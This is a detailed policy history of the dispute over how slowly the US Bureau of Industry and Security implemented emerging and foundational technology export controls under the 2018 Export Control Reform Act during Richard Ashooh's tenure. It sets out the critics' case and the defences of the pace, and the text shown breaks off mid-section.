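# The dispute over the slow US export controls on emerging technologies under Richard Ashooh, 2018–2020

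## What the 2018 law required and what BIS issued by the end of 2020

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs export controls on dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. In August 2018 Congress gave those controls a permanent legal basis in the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). Section 1758 of the act ordered the executive branch to identify and control "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. BIS asked the public for advice that November. By the end of 2020 it had controlled a few dozen specific items but had not finished a list of emerging technologies or one of foundational technologies. Critics said this was too slow. Richard Ashooh, who ran the bureau's export policy arm until July 2020, and other officials defended the pace.

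BIS controls exports mainly through the Commerce Control List, which describes items in close technical detail. Whether an exporter needs a licence for a listed item depends on its destination and what the buyer will do with it. Unlisted items under the bureau's jurisdiction are labelled EAR99, and exporters can send them to most places without a licence. Under ECRA, giving technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States usually counts as an export, so a control on a field of research can affect university laboratories and any company with foreign engineers.

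### Section 1758

Section 1758, part of the United States Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019), requires the President to establish and lead a "regular, ongoing interagency process" with the Secretaries of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. The agencies must look for technologies that are essential to national security and fall outside the older legal classes of critical technology. Congress did not further define "emerging" and "foundational" technologies or explain how they differ.

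In choosing technologies, the agencies must weigh:

- how far other countries are developing the technology;
- what a control might do to its development in the United States;
- how well a control would limit its spread abroad.

The process must draw on public and classified information, an advisory committee of outside experts, and cases from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the Treasury-led group that reviews foreign investments for security risk. It must also include a notice and comment period, in which the public can respond to what the government is considering.

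Once the agencies have identified a technology, the Secretary of Commerce "shall establish appropriate controls" on it. The Secretary can choose the level of control, but must at least require a licence for exports to countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo such as the one on China. Congress also allowed interim controls, such as telling a particular company that it now needs a licence. The Secretary of State must then propose the technology to the relevant multilateral groups, whose member states agree on common control lists. If a group has not adopted the proposal after three years, the responsible US agency may decide whether security concerns justify keeping the control unilaterally.

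Section 1758 sets no deadline for identifying a technology or issuing a control. It requires Commerce to report to CFIUS and to Congress at least every 180 days, and the advisory committee should meet at least every 120 days. The next provision, Section 1759, gave the Secretary 270 days from 13 August 2018, until 10 May 2019, to carry out the results of a different review, which covered licence requirements for countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo. In *Unfinished Business* (2021), Emma Rafaelof, a policy analyst at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), an advisory body that Congress created, recorded that this review ran through 2019 and 2020 and that BIS had never directly confirmed finishing it.

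BIS missed no statutory deadline for emerging technologies, because the law set none. Section 1758 also does not require a separate list of them, although Rafaelof, like many others, describes the task as creating and maintaining one. Both sides of the later dispute could find support in the law. The duty to identify and control these technologies was mandatory, and ECRA's statement of policy calls for an export control system that is "transparent, predictable, and timely". But the same statement gives grounds for caution. The government is to use controls only after full consideration of their effect on the US economy. According to the statement, multilateral controls are "most effective", and unilateral ones generally work less well where foreign suppliers already sell the item widely.

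The choice of technologies also affected the review of foreign investment. Congress passed ECRA together with the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), which widened CFIUS's powers. Rafaelof explains that once a technology is named as emerging or foundational, the parties to certain foreign investments in it must notify CFIUS, when notification might otherwise have been voluntary.

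### The advance notice of November 2018

BIS took its first public step on 19 November 2018, three months after the law passed. It published an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, a request for comment that an agency issues before it proposes any rule. BIS's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) controlled nothing. It set out 14 broad categories in which the government might find specific technologies to control:

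- biotechnology;
- artificial intelligence and machine learning;
- position, navigation and timing;
- microprocessors;
- advanced computing;
- data analytics;
- quantum information and sensing;
- logistics;
- additive manufacturing (such as 3D printing);
- robotics;
- brain-computer interfaces;
- hypersonics;
- advanced materials;
- advanced surveillance.

BIS gave examples under most of these headings, 45 by Rafaelof's count (46 with the single entry for faceprint and voiceprint technologies). Artificial intelligence had the most, with eleven, including neural networks and deep learning, reinforcement learning, computer vision, natural language processing, expert systems, voice cloning and deepfakes, AI cloud technologies and AI chipsets. Together they covered nearly the whole field as it stood in 2018, and a control that broad would have applied to a phone's speech recognition as well as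 a weapon's targeting software. BIS presented the categories as areas to search, and wrote that it wanted specific technologies it could control effectively without harming US leadership in science and industry. It also ruled out extending its jurisdiction to "fundamental research", which the export regulations do not cover.

The questions BIS put to the public show that its work was still at an early stage. BIS asked how to define emerging technology, what criteria to apply within each category, where to look for candidates and which other categories to review. It also asked how far development had come in the United States and abroad, how controls would affect US leadership and how mature a technology should be before the government considered controlling it. BIS promised a separate notice on foundational technologies and asked whether to treat them and emerging technologies as separate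 types.

BIS first set a comment deadline of 19 December 2018, then extended it to 10 January 2019. Rafaelof counts 246 responses from industry, academics and other experts.

### Ashooh's post and the vacancy above it

Matthew Borman, a career official, signed the advance notice as Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration. He reported to Ashooh, a political appointee whom the Senate had confirmed as Assistant Secretary in August 2017. Ashooh had spent much of his career as an executive at a defence electronics business that passed from Lockheed to BAE Systems. *Richard Ashooh*, a profile by the Carsey School of Public Policy in New Hampshire, where he is a senior fellow, describes the post as responsible for US dual-use export control policy. Five BIS offices reported to him, including those for nonproliferation, technology transfer and exporter services. The Assistant Secretary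 also chairs the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where several agencies try to settle security-related export questions. Ashooh later became head of global government affairs at Lam Research, which makes semiconductor manufacturing equipment.

Under ECRA, the Under Secretary for Industry and Security carries out the Secretary of Commerce's export control functions with the help of two assistant secretaries. Ashooh was one of them, and the other was responsible for enforcement. Section 1758 gives the job of identifying technologies to an interagency process and the job of approaching multilateral groups to the Secretary of State. Ashooh could prepare rules, argue for them among the agencies and sign them, but he could not decide alone that a technology was emerging or foundational.

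For most of Ashooh's tenure, the office directly above him had no Senate-confirmed holder. Mira Ricardel was under secretary from August 2017 to April 2018, according to FreightWaves' *BIS pockmarked by vacancies*. Nazak Nikakhtar, an assistant secretary elsewhere in Commerce, then took on the duties alongside her own, and President Trump nominated her for the job in April 2019. She gave up the acting role that August. Reuters' *Nominee to head US export controls bureau withdraws* cites one anonymous person familiar with the matter, who thought internal divisions at the bureau may have hampered Nikakhtar, known as a China hawk, as she tried to define policies.

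The gap in BIS's leadership lasted about three months. Cordell Hull joined the bureau in November 2019 and led it for the following year, as Freifeld (2020) reported for Reuters when Hull announced his departure. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Cordell A. Hull* gives his title as acting under secretary. Through the rest of 2019 and 2020, BIS usually had someone in charge, but never anyone the Senate had confirmed for that office.

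Ashooh's resignation took effect on 16 July 2020. Freifeld (2020), in *U.S. Commerce official resigns, viewed as moderating voice on China export issues*, reported that people familiar with him regarded him as neither a hardliner nor a dove. Kevin Wolf, a Washington lawyer and former Commerce official, called him "thoughtful and rational, neither an ideologue nor a pushover". Ashooh had signed a rule letting US companies work with the Chinese telecommunications firm Huawei on industry standards, and had a part in letting General Electric keep supplying engines for a Chinese airliner. But he had also approved adding the video surveillance company Hikvision and dozens of other Chinese entities to the Commerce Department's blacklist. None of Freifeld's examples concerns Section 1758, so his reputation is weak evidence of how he handled emerging technologies.

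His post was then vacant for well over a year. Thea Rozman Kendler filled it on 20 December 2021, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Presidential Nominees Join the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2022).

### What BIS issued in 2019 and 2020

| Date | Type of document | What it covered | Unilateral or multilateral | Ashooh in office? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2019 | Final rule | Five items: microwave transistors, software protecting electronics from electromagnetic pulses, post-quantum cryptography, underwater listening devices, aircraft for launching space rockets | Multilateral (Wassenaar Arrangement) | Yes |
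| 6 January 2020 | Interim final rule, in force at once | AI software for analysing geospatial imagery | Unilateral | Yes |
| 17 June 2020 | Final rule | 24 precursor chemicals for chemical weapons, single-use cultivation chambers, a coronavirus | Multilateral (Australia Group) | Yes |
| 27 August 2020 | Advance notice | Foundational technologies; no item controlled | Neither | No, he had left |
| 5 October 2020 | Final rule | Six items, including additive manufacturing machines, chipmaking tools, and hacking and surveillance tools | Multilateral (Wassenaar Arrangement) | No, he had left |
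| 6 November 2020 | Proposed rule, not yet in force | Software for machines that assemble genetic material, often called gene-editing software | Unilateral unless the Australia Group followed | No, he had left |

Three of the four rules in force by the end of 2020 carried out decisions the United States had reached with other governments. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agrees common control lists for conventional arms and dual-use technology, had adopted the five items in the May 2019 rule in December 2018. BIS's *Implementation of Certain New Controls on Emerging Technologies Agreed at Wassenaar Arrangement* (2019) selected them from a larger batch for early action because it considered them new or still developing and essential to US security. The transistors, for instance, are useful in fire-control radars and jammers, and the listening devices in anti-submarine warfare.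 Nikakhtar signed the rule. The law firm Akin Gump, in *Commerce Department Imposes Controls on Five Types of 'Emerging Technologies'*, read the items as meeting the same standard as Section 1758 and added that BIS had not yet announced any plans for unilateral controls under that provision.

BIS's June 2020 rule, *Implementation of the February 2020 Australia Group Intersessional Decisions*, makes the link to Section 1758 explicit. The Australia Group, whose members coordinate controls on items usable for chemical and biological weapons, had agreed on the changes that February. The rule states that BIS had identified the 24 chemicals and the cultivation chambers as emerging technologies, through the interagency process, before the group added them to its lists. The rule also covered the coronavirus, a relative of the one that causes Middle East respiratory syndrome, but did not label it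 an emerging technology. The controls were narrow. BIS expected them to produce no more than 25 extra licence applications a year, and Rafaelof could see no direct relation between them and the 14 categories of 2018.

The October 2020 rule came closer to those categories. The law firm Wiley, in *Commerce Publishes New Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2020), traced the rule's six technologies to the Wassenaar meeting of December 2019. They took ten months to go from that meeting to a BIS rule, while the May 2019 items had taken five months. BIS later counted 37 technologies across its four rules, a total that is correct only if each of the 24 chemicals counts as one technology.

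The control on geospatial software was the exception because the United States imposed it alone. Ashooh signed the rule, BIS's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020). It required a licence for every destination except Canada, but only for programs that did all four of the following: let a user mark objects such as vehicles or houses in an image; evened out differences of scale, colour and rotation among the samples; trained a deep convolutional neural network on them; and used the trained network to find similar objects elsewhere.

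BIS placed the software in a temporary class it had created in 2012 for items that may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage. A listing in this class lapses after a year unless BIS extends it, and the government has to seek multilateral agreement during that time. BIS planned to do so through the Wassenaar Arrangement. BIS did not cite Section 1758 in the rule, so lawyers were unsure whether the software was the first emerging technology controlled under the law. Two years later, BIS (2022) described the software as an emerging technology.

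BIS's other unilateral plan was still a proposal when 2020 ended. Its *Commerce Control List* (2020), published in November, proposed controlling software that can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data. BIS already controlled the machines that the software runs, but it was concerned that someone could use the software with them to make pathogens or toxins without first obtaining any controlled organism or genetic material. The proposal did grow out of the 2018 exercise, at least formally, since BIS cited Section 1758 and noted that biotechnology had been one of the categories. But none of the 36 biotechnology comments it received then had specifically addressed controls on this software, so the bureau had to ask again and took comments until 21 December. It expected about 15 licence applications a year.

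BIS had made the least progress on foundational technologies. The notice it had promised in November 2018 appeared 21 months later, six weeks after Ashooh left, and was again signed by Borman. In that notice, *Identification and Review of Controls for Certain Foundational Technologies* (2020), BIS described them as technologies that may warrant stricter controls if a present or potential use threatens US security. It proposed to examine lightly controlled items, including EAR99 items. Its examples were semiconductor manufacturing equipment and the associated software, lasers, sensors and underwater systems, many of which it tied to military innovation in China, Russia or Venezuela. BIS also asked whether it should control some of these by end use or end user, instead of or as well as controlling the technology itself. The first of its eight questions was how to further define foundational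 technologies. Rafaelof counts 54 comments in reply. By the end of 2020, BIS had issued no control on a foundational technology.

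## The case that BIS was too slow

BIS's critics in Congress mainly charged that Commerce had failed to keep its side of a bargain. Section 1758 set no deadline, so they could not accuse BIS of missing one.

### The bargain of 2018

David Hanke, who helped draft FIRRMA as an aide to its author, Senator John Cornyn of Texas, gave the fullest account of that bargain. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Hanke (2021) described two powers that early versions of the bill would have given to CFIUS but Congress gave to Commerce instead.

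Cornyn worried that Chinese firms could get technology without investing in the United States, by pressing a US company to form a joint venture in China and share its know-how. His original bill, introduced in November 2017, would have let CFIUS review joint ventures abroad when the US company transferred both intellectual property and know-how related to a critical technology. US companies with large operations in China fought the provision, and Congress dropped it and instead told Commerce to control foundational technologies. Hanke says the drafters were thinking of older generations of semiconductors, which Commerce no longer controlled but US firms still knew best how to make.

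The other was the power to decide which further technologies were essential to national security, and so which investments CFIUS could examine. The version of the bill the Senate passed on 18 June 2018 gave this power to CFIUS itself, but House negotiators moved it to Commerce after what Hanke calls a burst of last-minute lobbying. He says the bill's opponents were more comfortable with Commerce because it had generally worried far less about technology flowing to China.

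Four years after the law passed, Michael McCaul, the lead Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the joint-venture half of the deal "a critical compromise" in the committee's *McCaul on BIS Decision to Change Terminology, Dodge Statutory Responsibility*. He said CFIUS lost jurisdiction over outbound joint ventures "in exchange for BIS identifying and controlling" the technologies, and complained that BIS had still not identified any foundational technology. Ashooh had left about two years earlier, and McCaul directed the complaint at the bureau.

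There is good evidence that an exchange of this kind took place. A 2018 alert from the law firm Akin Gump, *Commerce Gives Industry 30 Days to Provide Comments Regarding Possible Export Controls*, gives the same origin for Section 1758. Eric Hirschhorn, who ran BIS under President Obama, also confirmed that he and others had talked FIRRMA's sponsors out of a separate CFIUS technology list. But in testimony printed in the Senate Banking Committee's *Export Control Reform Implementation* (2020), he gave a different reason. He had argued that a body without export control expertise should not draw up a list that might duplicate existing ones.

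The two accounts imply different standards for judging BIS. If Congress turned to export controls to win over opponents of a tougher bill, BIS owed it prompt and fairly broad controls in return. If Congress chose the established export control system on its merits, it also accepted that system's practice of consulting widely and drafting controls narrowly. Hanke has strong evidence that FIRRMA's drafters wanted a list of each kind of technology, but weaker evidence that the law required those lists. He acknowledged that Section 1758 calls for an "ongoing" process, and he also blamed Congress for creating "a flawed construct".

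### Why CFIUS depended on BIS

Before FIRRMA, CFIUS could review a deal only if it might give a foreign investor control of a US business. That left out most venture capital, where investors typically buy a small stake in a young company. A Defense Department study that Hanke counts among the foundations of the law found that Chinese investors took part in 10 to 16 per cent of all venture deals from 2015 to 2017. FIRRMA therefore gave CFIUS authority over some minority stakes. For a technology company, the rules work like this:

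1. CFIUS first asks whether the US company produces, designs, tests or develops a "critical technology". The term covers the State Department's munitions list, key parts of the Commerce Control List, and any emerging or foundational technology identified under Section 1758.
2. It then asks what the investor gets besides shares. The deal qualifies if the investor gains access to nonpublic technical information, a seat or observer's place on the board, or a say in decisions about the technology.
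3. If both answers are yes, CFIUS can review the deal. In some cases the parties must notify it before they close.

CFIUS cannot review a foreign minority stake in a start-up whose technology BIS has not controlled, however important that technology may be. The exceptions are start-ups that run critical infrastructure or hold sensitive personal data.

The duty to notify CFIUS depended on BIS's work as well. Nova Daly, who once ran the CFIUS process at the Treasury, told the Senate Banking Committee that a pilot programme already required filings for critical technology deals in 27 industries. Parties had to file 45 days before completing a deal or risk a penalty as large as the deal. In September 2020 CFIUS replaced the industry test with one based on export licensing. Filing became mandatory if the US company would need an export licence to send its technology to the investor, which tied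 the duty more closely to BIS's controls.

Hanke illustrated the gap with the example of a Chinese or Russian state-owned enterprise that buys 10 per cent of a Silicon Valley quantum computing company and takes a seat on its board. If BIS had not controlled that company's specific technology, CFIUS could not review the deal. He conceded that this was a worst case and perhaps unlikely. He also inferred, without giving a count of cases, that in three years CFIUS had probably not reviewed a single minority investment because of a technology controlled under Section 1758. The gap applied only to minority stakes, since CFIUS could still review any purchase that gave a foreign buyer control.

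Hanke's point about timing is harder to answer. He agreed that multilateral controls are usually better for regulating exports, because foreign competitors face the same limits. But a new control can take two to three years to get through the Wassenaar Arrangement, and a start-up can raise money from a foreign investor long before that. By waiting for other governments, BIS may have produced better export controls but left CFIUS without jurisdiction over such investments in the meantime.

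### The missed forecasts

The closest thing to a timetable is BIS officials' own predictions. The first were about the advance notice on foundational technologies. In June 2019 a senior Commerce official said it would appear in "weeks, not months", and in July Matthew Borman, Ashooh's deputy, again said "weeks". Export Compliance Daily reports both predictions in *Commerce Releasing Proposed Emerging Tech Controls in 'Next Few Weeks'*, but does not name the June official.

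At the bureau's annual conference on 10 July 2019, Ashooh said BIS would issue proposed rules on emerging technologies in "weeks, but not months". According to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Ross Expands on Huawei Export License Policy* (2019), some observers took this for a throwaway line. The law firm Pillsbury, however, passed it on to clients in *Update on U.S. Government Review of "Emerging and Foundational" Technologies*. Ashooh also said that the controls would be "iterative" and that the process would have no end, so he was not promising a finished list. On the same panel, Nazak Nikakhtar, then acting under secretary, said she hoped to issue the foundational notice "very soon".

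Ten weeks later neither document had appeared. On 17 September Karen Nies-Vogel, director of the BIS Office of Exporter Services, told an advisory committee that the bureau aimed to publish both before the end of the year (Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, *BIS Hopes for Emerging, Foundational Rules by Year End*, 2019).

On 29 October Borman shortened the forecast for emerging technologies to the "next few weeks" and said he expected the proposals before December. He still forecast the foundational notice for the end of the year. Eileen Albanese, another BIS office director, said the emerging technology rules would come "shortly", according to Fortnam (2019), in *Commerce official*.

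By 13 December 2019, Borman had told a forum in Brussels that he had hoped the emerging technology proposals would already be published, but that "early next year" was now realistic. He expected the foundational technology notice in "early January". Export Compliance Daily's *BIS to Propose First Set of Emerging Tech Controls in Six Areas* adds that BIS was also behind in preparing its 2020 proposals for the Wassenaar Arrangement. Borman said officials had "optimistically called" the several interagency working groups researching the technologies "sprint groups".

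Ashooh's last forecast was right about one rule, the control on geospatial imagery software, which came out on 6 January 2020. But the notice on foundational technologies did not appear until 27 August, more than a year after officials first said it was weeks away. At that point, the law firm Wiley observed in *Commerce Seeks Comments on Foundational Technologies, Potential Export Controls and CFIUS Impacts* (2020), BIS had yet to issue a rule arising from its 2018 request for comments on emerging technologies. The first proposed rule of the kind he had forecast, on software for machines that assemble genetic material, followed in November 2020, sixteen months after he spoke and four months after he left.

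Only the 10 July forecast was in Ashooh's name. Borman reported to him, though, and Nies-Vogel ran one of his offices, so the missed dates reflect on the part of BIS he managed. They are better evidence of bad forecasting than of idleness, since other agencies still had to clear the drafts. But they undercut any suggestion that BIS had always expected the work to take this long.

### Growing impatience in Congress

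When the Senate Banking Committee held a hearing on the new law on 18 July 2019, eight days after Ashooh's forecast, senators were not yet complaining about the pace. Mike Crapo, the Republican chairman, described BIS as busy with the public's comments and noted the link to CFIUS filings. Sherrod Brown, the senior Democrat, called the subject complicated and said that "we need to get it right". He wanted any unilateral control to be written with a multilateral agreement in mind. Pat Toomey complained about too much control, because the government had refused to let a Pennsylvania company bid to supply decades-old piston engine technology for a Chinese drone project.

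Jon Tester, a Montana Democrat, criticized the administration most sharply, objecting that it had sent nobody to answer questions. The outside witnesses were patient too. Hirschhorn asked the committee to give ECRA "time to work", and Daly thought BIS was making good progress. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican who became the loudest critic of the delay, sat on the committee, but its published record contains no question from him.

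Four months later, on 18 November 2019, Cotton and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, wrote to Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross. Their letter, reproduced in the Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Schumer Urge Commerce Department to Implement Export Controls* (2019), described FIRRMA and ECRA as "two sides of the same coin". The Treasury had released draft rules for FIRRMA in September, but the senators said Commerce had been slow to act on ECRA.

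The senators asked what had happened since the comment period on emerging technologies closed in January. They wanted to know whether Commerce had set up a regular interagency working group, and whether it had developed interim controls and worked with the State Department to propose them to multilateral groups. They also asked whether companies were still transferring these technologies as they had before the law. On the separate review of licence requirements for countries under a US arms embargo, their questions included whether Commerce would change its controls on military users in China.

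Cotton and Schumer wrote that they understood "the technical challenges of evaluating cutting-edge technologies" and the department's staffing and institutional problems, but they wanted the reviews done "as quickly and thoroughly as possible". They did not mention Ashooh.

The senators said in their letter that Section 1758 required interim controls, but it only permits them. They were right that the Treasury had moved faster, but Washington Tariff & Trade Letter noted that FIRRMA required the Treasury's final rules to take effect by 13 February 2020. Commerce had no such deadline for emerging technologies, and it had to judge individual technologies as well as write procedures. The senators' strongest point concerned the arms embargo review, whose legal deadline had passed six months earlier.

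Cotton dropped the concessions within a month. In a statement to Reuters, he said he was "disappointed at the lack of political will" at Commerce and accused "bureaucrats and industry shills" of doing nothing while China bought technology with clear military uses. The statement appeared in *U.S. initial crackdown on advanced tech exports appears more restrained than feared* (Alper, 2019), an article about an internal Commerce document that does not fit his accusation very well. The document showed five draft rules in progress, covering cooling equipment for quantum computers, 3D printing for explosives, a new transistor design, chemicals used to make the nerve agent Novichok, and single-use chambers for chemical reactions. Two of the drafts had gone to Commerce's policy office on 19 November, the day after the senators' letter.

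So BIS was doing the work, and Cotton gave no evidence that a lack of will was delaying it. But the document did support his case that BIS was too slow. BIS planned to submit the five rules to international bodies before they took effect. Alper reported that this would probably take until mid-2021 at the earliest. By the end of 2020, BIS had issued no control on the quantum cooling equipment or the transistor design.

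In interviews published in April 2020, three other senators also wanted more done but were less sure whom to blame. Marco Rubio, a Florida Republican, did not think Commerce had always been the problem. *Do More to Restrict Emerging Tech Exports to China*, in Communications Daily, quotes him as saying, "If there's a problem, it usually comes out of Treasury." The Cotton–Schumer letter, by contrast, had presented the Treasury as the example to follow. Both views could be right, since the Treasury could issue its own rules quickly and still resist another department's. But Rubio gave no example, the Treasury did not comment, and Section 1758 does not name it among the departments in the identification process.

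Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, urged the administration to speed up but had not heard of any deliberate delay. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, asked for more aggressive action, praised the new CFIUS rules, and acknowledged that officials might be doing more than he knew. A BIS spokesperson replied that the department had already controlled six emerging technologies, which matches the count of five Wassenaar items from May 2019 plus the geospatial software. But Communications Daily reported that the administration had issued no regulations under the 2018 authority. Part of the dispute was whether to count controls adopted through another process.

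### What companies complained about

The senators feared that technology was reaching China while BIS deliberated, but businesses and researchers were impatient because they did not know what they would be allowed to sell or share, or with whom. Jim Hendler, who chaired the technology policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, told Communications Daily that the wait was "having a chilling effect". The article, *Commerce Delays on Tech Controls Frustrate Industry*, reported that the delay was said to be hurting both business planning and research. At the October 2019 meeting, Borman said that some companies were starting to think about moving research and development abroad "because they don't know what's going to come out".

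This complaint was not directed at Ashooh either. Michael Petricone of the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, called Ashooh, Borman and their colleagues "a strong team" and "highly competent". He said companies were concerned because "they crave certainty".

Most of the comments on the 2018 notice had warned against controls that were too broad, so companies were not simply asking BIS to hurry. In June 2019 trade associations including the US Chamber of Commerce and the Semiconductor Industry Association wrote to Ross to ask for more time to comment on the coming notice on foundational technologies, as the title of USTelecom's *Business Community Urges Secretary Ross to Allow Sufficient Time for Input* (2019) indicates. Commerce officials at first resisted a 60-day comment period, but by October Borman was promising one. A quick, sweeping list might have satisfied Cotton, but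 it was what these companies feared most.

Doug Jacobson, a trade lawyer, told Communications Daily in the spring of 2020 that some companies were relieved that the foundational technology effort had taken so long and hoped BIS would postpone the rules. Others in the trade thought this hope was unfounded.

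## How Ashooh, Commerce and former officials defended the pace

Ashooh seems never to have replied publicly to the critics of 2019 and 2020. The available record of his views on emerging technologies consists of testimony he gave before the criticism began, a few remarks in July 2019 and a statement to Congress in 2024. Most of the arguments for patience came from his deputy Matthew Borman, Commerce spokespeople, and former officials who had done similar work under earlier presidents.

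### What Ashooh said, and when

On 15 March 2018, five months before ECRA became law, Ashooh told a House subcommittee that BIS already had "existing tools to identify and deal with emerging technologies". In his *Statement of Richard E. Ashooh* (2018), he pointed to the bureau's specialists, the export regulations and its technical advisory committees, through which officials consult industry on fields such as sensors and information technology. He also mentioned two constraints that later defenders also raised. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State "review and clear any changes" to the export regulations, and controls are "significantly more effective" when other countries adopt them.

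He said BIS was reviewing how to make better use of its powers, and he committed it to a "systematic, proactive, and institutionalized" approach to emerging technologies.

On 6 September 2018, just over three weeks after ECRA passed, Ashooh testified before the Senate subcommittee that oversees Commerce's budget. In his written testimony, printed in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018), he called the US export control system "uniquely designed to identify and classify emerging technologies". He presented the new law as an addition to powers BIS already had. If he thought the existing system was well suited to the task, he had less reason to build a new one quickly, which may help explain the bureau's later pace.

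Ashooh only partly defended the pace at the BIS conference on 10 July 2019. He said the process would have no end, which implied that BIS should not be judged by whether it had finished a list. But neither he nor Nazak Nikakhtar, who spoke on the same panel, asked for more time. He forecast proposed rules within weeks, and she said BIS wanted to move "with all urgency", according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter.

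Ashooh made his fullest statement on 30 January 2024, again before a House subcommittee. By then he worked for Lam Research, a maker of chipmaking equipment with a stake in how far export controls reach and whether its foreign rivals face them too. In his *Statement of Richard Ashooh* (2024), he said his comments were his own and drew on his time at BIS. He urged policymakers to target specific security threats and to "cause no harm" to the American innovation they were trying to protect. He praised the two laws of 2018 for tying CFIUS's definition of critical technology to well-defined export control lists, which officials could update. He said that before those laws, agencies had wasted time on "debates instead of action".

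Critics of BIS could have agreed with most of this, since a list that officials can update helps CFIUS only if they update it. Ashooh also argued that unilateral policy "will ultimately fail" against China, but he called the existing multilateral groups "ill-suited for complex technology supply chains" and proposed a separate arrangement among the few countries that lead in fields such as quantum computing and semiconductors. BIS had put most of its 2019 and 2020 controls through the existing groups. Ashooh did not say whether he had held this view in office or discuss how quickly BIS had worked.

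### Writing a rule that exporters can follow

Eric Hirschhorn, a former head of BIS, based his defence of the pace on the need for clear rules. He argued at the Senate Banking Committee hearing of July 2019 that an export control must make clear what it forbids, since an exporter can go to prison for breaking it. Commerce could not simply publish a rule reading "Don't send advanced materials technology to China", he said, because companies would not know what it covered, and neither would the agents, prosecutors and juries who had to enforce it. He cited the principle that "a vague law is no law at all" from *United States v. Davis*, which the Supreme Court had decided the previous month.

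Hirschhorn thought emerging technologies were awkward to control because officials cannot describe a technology precisely until engineers are applying it in fairly specific ways. He advised officials to follow a technology's development, wait until military uses begin to "jell", and then control those uses. He also wanted companies to see drafts first, because government experts do not always know what is already on sale worldwide.

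Around the beginning of 2020, Hirschhorn answered the letter from Senators Cotton and Schumer in a China Business Review article, *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies*. He suggested that Congress might have ordered something close to a "null set", a category with nothing in it, and that this might explain why so little had happened in a year and a half. He did not fault the senators for pressing the matter, but he doubted that the new exercise would produce controls much different from those the old system would have produced.

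Kevin Wolf, who had held Ashooh's post before him, told Communications Daily in November 2019 that these controls were "far more difficult to get your brain around" than anything he had worked on at Commerce. Hirschhorn told the senators that Wolf, who had testified to them about six weeks earlier, agreed with his recommendations, the first of which was to give ECRA time to work.

Ben Buchanan of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology showed the Banking Committee how the problem applied to artificial intelligence. He divided a modern machine learning system into three parts:

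- **Data.** Companies already guard their large data sets, and contracts or government secrecy rules protect them better than export controls could.
- **Algorithms.** Researchers usually post their advances online, and decades of government attempts to stop computer code from crossing borders had mostly been futile.
- **Computing power.** This depends on physical hardware, which officials can control more easily. It was also increasingly important: OpenAI had estimated that the computing power used in leading systems grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018.

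Buchanan concluded that if export controls were useful in AI, it was probably for hardware, and most likely for the equipment used to make specialised AI chips. This supports BIS's reluctance to control AI broadly, since most of the AI examples in its 2018 notice were kinds of software. But Buchanan had also pointed officials towards chipmaking equipment, and BIS's first AI control, in January 2020, was instead on software for analysing geospatial imagery, though it covered one narrow application and not algorithms in general. Two controls on chipmaking technology followed in October, after other governments had agreed to them.

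The need for precision is a good reason why BIS could not turn its 14 categories into a control list, but a weaker explanation for the missed dates. By November 2019 BIS had draft rules on items as specific as cooling equipment for quantum computers, and two months later it defined the geospatial software by four technical tests. Hirschhorn himself described foundational technologies as "specific, well known" and widely available, so vagueness was not the obstacle there either. Borman did say in December 2019 that the foundational work had been more challenging than the emerging technology work, as Export Compliance Daily reported. That might excuse a late rule, but BIS was late in publishing a notice made up of questions, which imposed no requirements that anyone could violate.

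### Waiting for other countries

A US control does little to keep a product from China if a Japanese or German company will sell it instead. Hirschhorn told the senators he had heard unilateral controls compared to "damming half a river". He believed that very tight US controls had largely created the foreign competition in machine tools, commercial space equipment and thermal imaging. In the 1990s, some of his legal clients had told him they were moving research abroad because of the rules. He said the United States had narrowly avoided the same result with computers and encryption by relaxing its controls.

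Hirschhorn thought the problem was worst for foundational technologies. China could not legally buy the most advanced chips, because several countries already controlled them. But it also wanted large volumes of older chips for consumer goods, and the multilateral groups had largely stopped controlling those chips. If the United States alone cut them off, he expected China to buy them elsewhere, which would hurt American companies and workers.

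ECRA requires officials to consider what foreign suppliers could offer. BIS officials said in July 2019 that they were doing so, according to Pillsbury. This work takes time, and agreeing on a control with other governments takes longer.

Nova Daly, the former Treasury official who testified beside Hirschhorn, largely agreed with him but wrote that a technology's availability abroad should not automatically rule out a targeted unilateral US control. He also pointed out a weakness in multilateral controls. Member states agree on which items to control, but each decides how readily to grant licences, so companies in strict countries can still lose sales to companies in lenient ones. Daly understood that BIS was trying to form a group of like-minded countries to align their licensing policies.

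Section 1758 also allows BIS to impose a unilateral control while the State Department seeks agreement abroad. For urgent items, BIS had its temporary class, which it used for the geospatial software. Skadden's *Commerce Department Will Move Forward* (2020) told clients that January that BIS was also planning controls on certain nerve-agent chemicals and on single-use cultivation chambers. The law firm expected a rule within weeks, but could not tell whether BIS would use the temporary class at once or wait for the multilateral bodies. BIS waited for the Australia Group and issued its rule in June.

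Waiting a few months was probably worthwhile for chemicals that many countries can make. The case for waiting is much weaker when an American start-up leads its field and a foreign investor wants a stake in it. A unilateral control would at least have let CFIUS review the deal, even if it did little to stop exports from other countries. Relying on other governments also required BIS to have proposals ready for them, and by December 2019 it was behind on those too.

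### Other departments, and too few experts

BIS could not publish a control on its own. Hirschhorn told the Banking Committee that any change to the control lists essentially needs a consensus of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy. In practice, one unconvinced department could delay a draft.

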